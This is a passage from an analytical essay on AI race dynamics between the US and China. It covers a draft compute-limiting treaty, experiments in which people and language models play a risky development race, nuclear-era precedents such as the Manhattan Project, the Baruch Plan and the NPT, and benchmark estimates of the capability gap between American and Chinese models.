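| China | The chance to overtake | Its existing models and chips, a founding seat, and protection from an American superintelligence |
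| Other members | Their own frontier development | Security and access to AI for permitted uses, but no founding seat |
| Non-members | Access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Freedom from the treaty's obligations, but with the threat of sanctions or sabotage |

Scher and colleagues list among the draft's drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but it preserves part of that lead. A country whose best models are above the new limit can keep running them, while a laggard is not allowed to train equivalent models. More chips also let the leader run more copies. However, the leader can no longer use its chips and researchers to pull further ahead. Below the limit, laggards can catch up using approved methods, and distillation might let them copy some of what the larger models can do.

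A leader would therefore give up more under the draft than under the other agreements. In the technology-sharing pact the leader wins, and in the moratorium model it probably does. Under the draft nobody wins, and development might resume only in a globally monitored project. A leader that hopes to dominate has little reason to sign unless it greatly fears disaster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025.

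MIRI expects each government to suspect the other of hiding chips, which is Fearon's problem of private information. Its draft agreement therefore has intelligence agencies and inspectors locate existing chips and track new ones. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach the banned level, but concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters that small. If a cheater could link a hundred such clusters efficiently, they would reach the banned level in about a week.

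The draft restricts research to slow improvements in AI methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, an unmonitored run of 10²² operations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today in a little over four years. Banning the research would stop this if governments could enforce the ban on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research.

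The draft tracks new chips but lets countries keep the ones they have, so a country that openly quit could quickly start a large training run. If the chips and the factories that make them were dismantled, starting one could take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose the milder rule to preserve the benefits of existing AI and make agreement more likely. They also warn that limits on training won't be enough if a model that can largely automate AI research already exists. Governments would then also have to control how people run models, which would take away much of what the draft lets the leader keep.

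## Experiments with people and language models

The models above assume that rivals work out what is in their interest and act on it, but real people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments with contests, people often took bigger risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took everything. Few of those contests let players go faster by accepting a danger that built up from round to round, so the researchers designed an AI race that did.

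### A race for £2

Paid online participants played in pairs, each as a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid between 0.6 and 2.4 points, and the unsafe move always paid more than the safe one.

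At the end of the race, only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in a third of the rounds faced a 30% risk.

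For a race of nine rounds, the rules imply these expected earnings per player, in points:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Two careful players do well, but either can earn much more by making a single unsafe move, because the smallest lead wins the whole prize. The original race model by Armstrong and colleagues has the same rule and also leaves out luck. When the maximum risk is 10%, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones.

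The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, all from the second round onwards. On average, participants played unsafe 58% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main hypotheses. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected players' appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to affect how often they played unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Unsafe play was 56% in both of these groups and 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later.

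People also responded to danger much less sharply than theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which strategies spread if they earn more. At its main settings, the model predicts 99% unsafe play at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest, according to *Humans Are More Diverse*, a follow-up study by Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026). The model comes close to the observed figures only with so much randomness that earnings barely affect which strategies spread. This is a reason to treat the exact thresholds in the earlier models with caution, since they also depend on players responding precisely to payoffs.

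### Copying the rival

The clearest pattern, which came from unplanned analyses, was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, for a player who had just played safe in a roughly level race, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move was unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That difference would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

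Players who opened with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later, although this link is only marginally significant in the fullest regression.

The models of races over time give reason to expect copying, because in them a developer's restraint can depend on what it thinks its rival will do. If copying works in both directions, visible caution by one company could make another more cautious. The regression can't prove this, because every move depends on the whole history of the race, and Fernández Domingos and Han describe their coefficients as associations rather than causal effects.

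### Whether a lead made players careful

The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player further ahead was less likely to choose unsafe development, with a coefficient of −0.296 for each step of lead (p = 0.048). Starting from a 50% chance of an unsafe move, this implies about 43% for a player one step ahead and 57% for a player one step behind. But the effect is not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice (−0.238, p = 0.113), or in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered (−0.286, p = 0.064).

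The pattern doesn't extend to players who had just made an unsafe move. For them, the regression adds 0.466 to the coefficient (p = 0.011). If the rival had played safe, the total is +0.17, so a leader who had just gained ground by taking a risk showed no sign of playing more safely. In a simpler regression with one coefficient for all situations, players who were further ahead played slightly less safely (0.106, p < 0.1). With the first-round choice included, the coefficient falls to 0.065 and is not significant.

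In this game, unsafe moves are also the only way to get ahead. Both players start level and every safe move is worth the same, so whoever plays unsafe more often must win. Pham and colleagues report that winners played unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points, but the rules guarantee a difference in that direction. A leader in this experiment has already taken risks, whereas a real company or country may be ahead because it has more chips or better researchers. Giving a randomly chosen player a head start would show whether the lead itself changes behaviour.

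The payoffs may also explain why some laggards were reckless. Because losers can't suffer a setback, a player who is going to lose anyway loses nothing by making an unsafe move and earns a little more in that round. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind, but a player who felt no fear and just wanted a few extra points would behave the same way. The laggard who gambles in the model by Stafford and colleagues makes a more serious decision, because it risks a disaster that would harm both itself and the leader.

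### From players to companies and governments

A setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, much as a product recall mainly hurts the company responsible. The experiment therefore doesn't test how people behave when one side's mistake could ruin both. A shared danger might make players more careful. It might also make them hurry to finish first if they trusted themselves more than their rival, as in the "Saviour's Trap".

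The tendency to copy a rival probably carries over better to companies than to governments. AI companies release products repeatedly and can see what their competitors have released, much as the players could see a rival's last move. A government has advisers, intelligence agencies and voters, and may consider losing a race intolerable, while these players risked a few pounds. The comparison is imperfect even for companies, because the players could see each other's exact progress. The game therefore can't show how uncertainty about who is ahead affects caution.

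### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues put seven language models into the two-player game: two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and three from Google. Each model played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People had played unsafe 56% of the time in those rounds. The Google models ranged from 73% for Gemini-3-Flash to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

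People differed from one another much more than most models differed from run to run. A statistical method sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. Human players produced all 11, while nearly all the games by the two Claude models fell into two, both of which began with both sides making a safe move. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half its games fitted none of the patterns.

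The models also differed in what they responded to. The rival's last move was the best predictor of a person's next move, with 48% of the weight in a predictive analysis, compared with 14% for the gap between the players. Claude Sonnet 5 was similar, at 51% and 4%. For GPT-5-nano, the gap had 44% of the weight and the rival's last move had 4%. Claude Opus 5 responded to the stated risk, playing unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

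Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four or five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. In some races, the prompt described the company's executive as cautious, moderate or risk-seeking. The table gives the share of unsafe moves by companies that were in the lead (alone or tied) and by those in last place:

| Executive's attitude to risk | GPT-5-nano, leading | GPT-5-nano, last | GPT-5.4-nano, leading | GPT-5.4-nano, last |
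|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not described | 20% | 33% | 84% | 87% |
| Cautious | 6% | 12% | 3% | 0% (9 decisions) |
| Moderate | 41% | 33% | 96% | 91% |
| Risk-seeking | 63% | 50% | 99% | 100% (18 decisions) |

GPT-5-nano was safer in the lead than in last place when it was given no description of the executive's character. When the executive was described as moderate or risk-seeking, it was safer in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that this was because the companies that had taken the most risks were the ones that got ahead, the same problem as in the human experiment. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano. For both models, a sentence about the executive's character changed behaviour far more than position did.

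Adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models played unsafe. GPT-5-nano did so 16% of the time in races of three, 27% in races of four and 22% in races of five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of companies, so these figures are a poor test of the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

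It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. In a related test, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Whether the story around the game affected the model's moves then depended on which letter meant safe. Moves that look strategic may therefore come from the wording of the prompt.

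Models differ just as widely in single decisions. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 dilemmas based on AI risks. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma: each side does better by speeding up, no matter what the other does, but both do better if they both hold back than if they both speed up. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose restraint 98% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 9% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%.

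The two sides in these dilemmas are always in equal positions, so the benchmark doesn't show how a model would advise a side that was ahead or behind. It does suggest that different AI systems could give a government opposite advice on whether to race. If two rivals both relied on AI advice, each would have to guess both how capable the other was and which model it was consulting.

### Exercises with an uncertain rival

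*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a tabletop exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants played officials who discussed an invented crisis and had to advise the US president on how to respond. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have built a system that counted as AGI and asked the government for support.

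The participants could not be sure that either claim was realistic, so they did not know how large the gap was or who would be ahead in a year. They also disagreed about what a lead would be worth. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended hindering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasized safety more were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

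People who had received the same reports therefore disagreed about whether to restrict a rival, and their positions were related to their beliefs about the race and its dangers. This agrees with the models in which a state's willingness to take risks depends on how decisive it thinks the race is. But participants who already favoured confrontation may have been more inclined to believe the race was decisive. All six runs also used the same scenario, so they can't show whether a larger or more certain lead would have changed the advice. Everyone was on the American side, so nobody had to respond as China to being shut out.

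### Giving players a way to exclude

The RAND participants could at least recommend measures against a rival, while players in the AI race game, whether people or language models, could not. In August 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop Chinese AI development. Such an exercise would address exclusion directly, but a single one would still not separate the effect of the gap from that of the participants' opinions.

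A game with prizes could do that, but the prize would complicate the result. In the race for £2, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each over nine rounds. If one of them could remove the other at the start and still earn a point a round, it would get 109. It would gain by giving up anything less than 50 points to exclude a rival that posed no danger. It would therefore be hard to tell whether a player excluded its rival for safety or for the prize.

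Researchers could separate the two motives by comparing the present game with one in which any setback wiped out both players' earnings. If players paid more for exclusion in the second game, the extra amount would indicate how much they valued protection from a rival's mistakes. Researchers could then hide the rival's progress from some pairs to test whether doubt about who is ahead makes exclusion more attractive, as it does for the incumbent in Hsu and Lambrecht's patent model.

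## Nuclear and missile history

The stakes were much higher in the races for nuclear weapons and missiles than in those experiments, because governments risked their cities rather than a few pounds. The United States led most of these races, but it sometimes thought it was behind and at other times expected its lead to last far longer than it did. These episodes involve states rather than companies, and each one tests a common expectation about leads.

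### A bomb project that outlived its rival

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, did not slow down when its leaders learned they had no serious rival. This counts against the idea that a bigger lead makes its holder more cautious.

Fear of a German bomb initially drove the American bomb project. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, finds that this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. He had no intelligence to support this and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans did. The warning supported his case for speeding up the American work.

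German scientists knew about the same possibilities. But in 1942 they decided that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to build one soon, so they kept to a small research programme. According to TIME, Samuel Goudsmit, who led the American scientific mission to Germany, testified that top German physicists thought the Allies were even further from success. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how captured German physicists, who had believed they were far ahead, learned otherwise from the news of Hiroshima. The Allies had hurried because they thought they were behind when they were actually ahead, and the Germans had felt no such pressure.

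The Americans gave up their belief slowly:

- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere.
- In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that the Americans couldn't treat this as final while real doubts remained.
- In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told congressmen that the country was probably in a race. By June he was describing the race in the past tense.
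- In November 1944 Goudsmit concluded from captured documents and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. Groves apparently wasn't fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

Work on the bomb continued, but its purpose gradually shifted from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, which had no bomb. The shift may have begun early. Makhijani notes that planners named the Japanese fleet at Truk, a Pacific base, as a possible target but discussed using the bomb on Germany only vaguely.

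The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Some of Rotblat's colleagues stayed to see whether the bomb would work, and others because they hoped it would end the war with Japan or feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use it. Security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his departure could hardly start a debate.

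The American atomic bomb project is evidence against the idea that a large lead is enough to make a leader slow down. In the simplest race models, the leader mainly wants to finish ahead of its rival. The American government also wanted the bomb for its own sake, for use against Japan, and with the Soviet Union in mind as a future rival. Nobody can tell from one case which of these reasons mattered most.

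Fear of Germany may also have affected safety. Edward Teller, another physicist on the project, worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged a delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that ignition was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the preference for speed partly to uncertainty about German progress. They also quote Albert Einstein, who had urged President Franklin Roosevelt to act, as saying that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." But the test was in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, so fear of a German bomb can't explain why the Americans were still in a hurry.

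### A monopolist offers to share control

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place them under international control, even though a leader with a very large lead should have little interest in bargaining. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the offer took shape and why it failed.

In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's bomb materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be left at a great disadvantage if the system broke down. The financier Bernard Baruch then revised the plan and presented it to the United Nations in June. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered a few days later with a plan of his own:

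| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up only in the final stage | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | Swift punishment, which no state could veto | Penalties under each state's own laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

The order of the steps determined who would be vulnerable if the agreement collapsed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets first, and the United States could then have withdrawn having given up little. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that the United States wanted both revealed before deciding whether to continue. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have had to disarm almost at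 once.

Inspection created a similar problem, because inspectors with enough access to reassure the United States could also have shown the United States which Soviet plants to bomb. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

American officials disagreed about how long their monopoly would last. Groves usually said 20 years, but the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. President Harry Truman believed Groves, who could win arguments by citing secrets his opponents hadn't seen. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about 16 years earlier than Groves had predicted. Most Americans had overestimated Soviet progress, and in October 1947 about 60% thought the Soviet Union was already producing atomic bombs in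 quantity.

Secrecy kept even the United States' own military planners from knowing how many atomic bombs it had. In January 1946 they drew up an attack that needed 196, but at the end of that year the country had about seven.

Baruch and his advisers expected decades of American dominance and preferred no deal to a softer one. This fits the expectation that a side with a large lead bargains harder. Secretary of State James Byrnes, by contrast, accepted a more cooperative plan after he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with Moscow. How much the leading side will concede may therefore depend on what it gains from its lead as well as on the lead's size.

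A more accurate estimate of Soviet progress probably wouldn't have saved the plan, because Joseph Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspections. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as less conflict over Europe and Asia or rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces.

### Cornering the world's uranium

While diplomats discussed sharing control, Groves was trying to keep the Soviet Union from getting uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that a trust set up to buy nuclear materials for the United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's uranium output. If shutting a rival out delays it, control on that scale should have delayed the Soviet Union for a long time.

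American efforts to hold back the Soviet bomb program may have delayed it, but nobody knows how soon the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without them. Groves was wrong to think that Soviet uranium was too poor in quality to use quickly. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs also passed information to the Soviets, and Groves supported publishing an official account of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet secret police translated the account and printed 30,000 copies.

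The effect on the Americans is clearer. Groves's faith in the uranium monopoly supported his estimate that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Because he kept the monopoly secret, others couldn't properly challenge his reasoning. Many officials were so sure of the American lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

Some people, including several generals and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to use force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. But the American public was tired of war, and at the end of 1947 the US military had only 13 atomic bombs and little idea where to aim them. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the government's mistaken belief that it had a long lead may also have held it back, and that credible news of Soviet progress could have triggered calls for war. This fits the earlier inference that a leader gains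 most from shutting out a rival that is close behind.

### The missile gap

A decade later, the United States made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet missile strength. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear weapons between continents. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than they did. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief in a "missile gap" with exaggerated boasts. By 1961 the United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

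Sputnik was a real Soviet first that anyone could confirm, and Americans could see their own country launch a satellite less than four months later. The missile gap was a mistaken belief that the public had no way to correct, because the number of Soviet missiles was secret. Sputnik had shown only that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, not how many it was building.

The United States responded to the supposed gap by rushing to build missiles. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), the rush brought intercontinental missiles into service sooner, while officials sidelined dissent from the Army and Navy and kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years. Better intelligence later corrected the belief in a gap, but the missiles remained, and they leave a president only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack. Both countries were already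 developing such missiles, so the mistake can better explain when they were built and how many than why they were built at all.

The United States feared it was behind, which might have led it to seek limits on both sides, but it chose to catch up instead. This is only weak evidence against the idea that uncertainty helps agreement, because many officials were confidently wrong rather than uncertain. The episode is closer to the false alarm described earlier, in which a leader takes unnecessary risks because it underestimates its lead.

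Rivals can also be stronger than they seem. Americans underestimated the Soviet bomb project, and in 1946 the US Air Force dismissed accurate reports that the Soviet Union was copying its B-29 bomber. Wohlstetter (1974) found that after the missile gap, American officials underestimated how large Soviet offensive forces would become, even as the belief spread that they regularly overestimated them. His evidence included 51 predictions two defence secretaries had given Congress about deployments that had not yet visibly started.

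### Two rivals shut out everyone else

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 reserved nuclear weapons for five states, yet nearly all the countries it excluded eventually joined. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they get help with civilian nuclear energy. More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today.

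The United States and the Soviet Union built the nuclear nonproliferation regime together. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that they colluded much as companies do in a cartel. Each had seen how nuclear weapons could disrupt its own alliance, the Americans with France and the Soviets with China. Neither wanted to do all the work of stopping other countries from getting these weapons, or to let its rival take advantage of its efforts. Coercing every country would have taken too many resources, so they offered a bargain that most would accept and reserved coercion for the rest.

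Coe and Vaynman find support for this theory in data on how the superpowers treated states that refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the system substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies. The countries that Washington persuaded or coerced into giving up nuclear programmes included friendly ones, such as West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan (Bell 2023).

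*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) includes objections, the sharpest from the historian Leopoldo Nuti. He puts more weight on Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany. He also points out that the Soviet Union had gradually caught up in nuclear strength, so each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted a stable Europe. He therefore sees the treaty as part of a broader settlement between them. Nuti adds that both governments put non-proliferation second when it conflicted with other strategic aims. The United States, for example, set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme for a time.

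On either account, the superpowers were much closer to equal when they agreed to restrict others than they had been in 1946. This fits the idea that a large gap makes agreement harder, but relations between them had also changed in many other ways.

The treaty also shows that countries resist exclusion less when they get something in return. The excluded countries received useful technology, as in the technology-sharing pact modelled earlier. Many also had a superpower's protection, and they could expect the treaty to restrain their neighbours. But the treaty limited third countries and left the two leaders free to keep building weapons. It is therefore a better precedent for the United States and China jointly restricting others than for one of them restricting the other.

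Governments that sell nuclear technology coordinate their exports because buyers can otherwise play competing suppliers off against each other. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) warn in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that such controls tend to weaken when the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, for instance, a looser arrangement replaced the strict Western controls on exports to communist countries. Renewed rivalry can also weaken export controls. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that competition among the United States, China and Russia is now eroding the cooperation that non-proliferation relied on.

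### Weapons that great powers gave up

A limit that binds the leaders themselves is much rarer. After reviewing arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century, Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful weapon that had no military substitute. They explain away the apparent exceptions:

- The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that could harm the side using them. Nuclear weapons were a better substitute, and the convention had no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union violated it.
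- The Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which the superpowers had largely lost interest in doing. It limited deployment rather than development, and violations would have been fairly easy to see.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that didn't yet work well. The United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

Later treaties reduced the number of nuclear warheads. By then, each side could survive an attack and strike back, so extra warheads were worth little.

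This record is discouraging for anyone who wants the leading countries to limit AI, but even when a ban works, it is hard to show that the great powers gave up anything important, because the weapon may never develop far enough to prove its value. The cases are also too few to show that such an agreement is impossible.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think verified limits would be easiest to agree on before any country pulls far ahead, for the reason given in the earlier "veil of uncertainty" argument. A state or company that grows more confident of winning may want weaker rules, or rules that mainly keep others out. Baruch's negotiating position fits this pattern, but the researchers support the general claim mainly with a philosophical analogy.

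### The case for an international monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues want governments to consider again the central idea of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, that one international body should control the dangerous technology. For AI, that body might control the supply of advanced chips, so that nobody could build the most powerful systems without it.

Their main argument is that inspection would be easier if only one body were allowed enough computing power for large AI projects. Inspectors would then mainly have to check that nobody else had that much. If countries could run such projects up to some limit, inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee reasoned similarly when it unanimously rejected a system that relied on policing national nuclear programmes.

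The body's lead could also discourage challengers. If AI development favours whoever has the most resources, a project backed by many countries might get so far ahead that competing with it would seem pointless. A limit on everyone's development could instead keep several rivals close together and tempt each to cheat or skip precautions.

The body, or a group of states that took control of it, could use its power against everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest placing its data centres where major powers could destroy them, or requiring several countries to approve each large training run. They acknowledge that the original plan failed and that poorer countries would hesitate to trust such a body. They consider it too early to say whether a monopoly, verified limits or a treaty like the NPT would be most feasible for AI.

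### How far the comparison with AI goes

Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early nuclear years as essentially a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore think it is more useful to study how officials formed their beliefs than to draw conclusions from the outcome. They also had much less material on Soviet decisions than on American ones.

People also choose historical cases knowing how they ended. The fears of a German atomic bomb and of a missile gap are famous partly because they proved so wrong. Races in which both sides judged each other correctly make less striking warnings, so these examples can't show how often a leader misjudges its position.

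AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make it harder to restrict. Governments can observe nuclear tests and missile deployments more easily than AI development, and after Hiroshima, everyone knew the danger of nuclear weapons. Extra nuclear weapons eventually added little security, but nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar point. Most countries could also do without the materials for a bomb, but advanced AI may need the same chips as the rest of the economy. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that if it does, a treaty like the NPT would be very hard to establish.

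The biggest difference between AI development and early nuclear research is the role of private companies. Governments funded and controlled early nuclear research, so a few officials could decide who knew what and whether to continue. Several competing companies now lead AI development, each with customers and investors to satisfy. A government can't end the race just by changing its own plans, but it has legal power over companies that it lacks over a foreign state. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this could make limits on AI easier to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons, though they expect governments to take a larger part in development as the technology becomes more powerful.

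## Measurements of who is ahead

Anyone can test an AI model once a company has released it, whereas American officials in the 1950s had to guess how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Nearly every comparison of released models since 2023 has put the best American ones ahead of the best Chinese ones. Estimates of the lead published in 2026 range from about two months to nine.

### Eight months or two

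The most detailed estimate comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Its comparison covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, in five fields from mathematics to cybersecurity. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

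$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to the results, then compares how the best American and Chinese models have improved over time. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

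DeepSeek's own figures put the same model level with American models only two months old. The two estimates differ mainly because they rely on different tests:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (unpublished) | Software | 78% | 44% |
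| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% |

Developers can prepare for a public test, either deliberately or by training on web pages that contain the answers. This may explain part of why DeepSeek V4 does much worse on the two tests whose tasks developers can't easily see, but other differences between the tests probably matter too. The mathematics test is too easy to separate strong models, and the cybersecurity test, where the gap is widest, involves long practical tasks rather than exam questions.

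CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. But CAISI is an agency of one of the two rival governments. Keeping a test unpublished makes it harder to game, but the results are also harder to trust because outsiders can't repeat the test.

### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind on this index since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

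The size of the gap in months depends on how the analyst converts scores into time. Models rarely have identical scores, so *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) describes three options: compare the trailing model with the leader's model that scored just above it, with the one that scored just below it, or with a smooth line through all the leader's models. The first two can understate or overstate the gap. In October 2026, for example, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the gap at six to seven months.

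Sometimes a lead looks much larger in points than in months. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. But the leading score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take seven months. Both figures can be right because progress comes in jumps. If the leading models gain 8 points within four months, a model can trail them by 8 points and still be only four months behind.

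Open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. The strongest recent examples are Chinese, but a Chinese company may have a better model that it hasn't released for download. Other estimates of the gap are similar. A report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at cyberattacks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in October, did about as well on three simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June.

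A gap of a few months can look very large when expressed as a test score. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that an earlier version of Kimi scored 32.2% in joint American and British cyberattack tests in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

Another measure is how long a laggard takes to match a particular model. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of one American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). This measure can understate the gap, because the matched model may not have been the best available when it came out.

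### Record lows and a sudden widening

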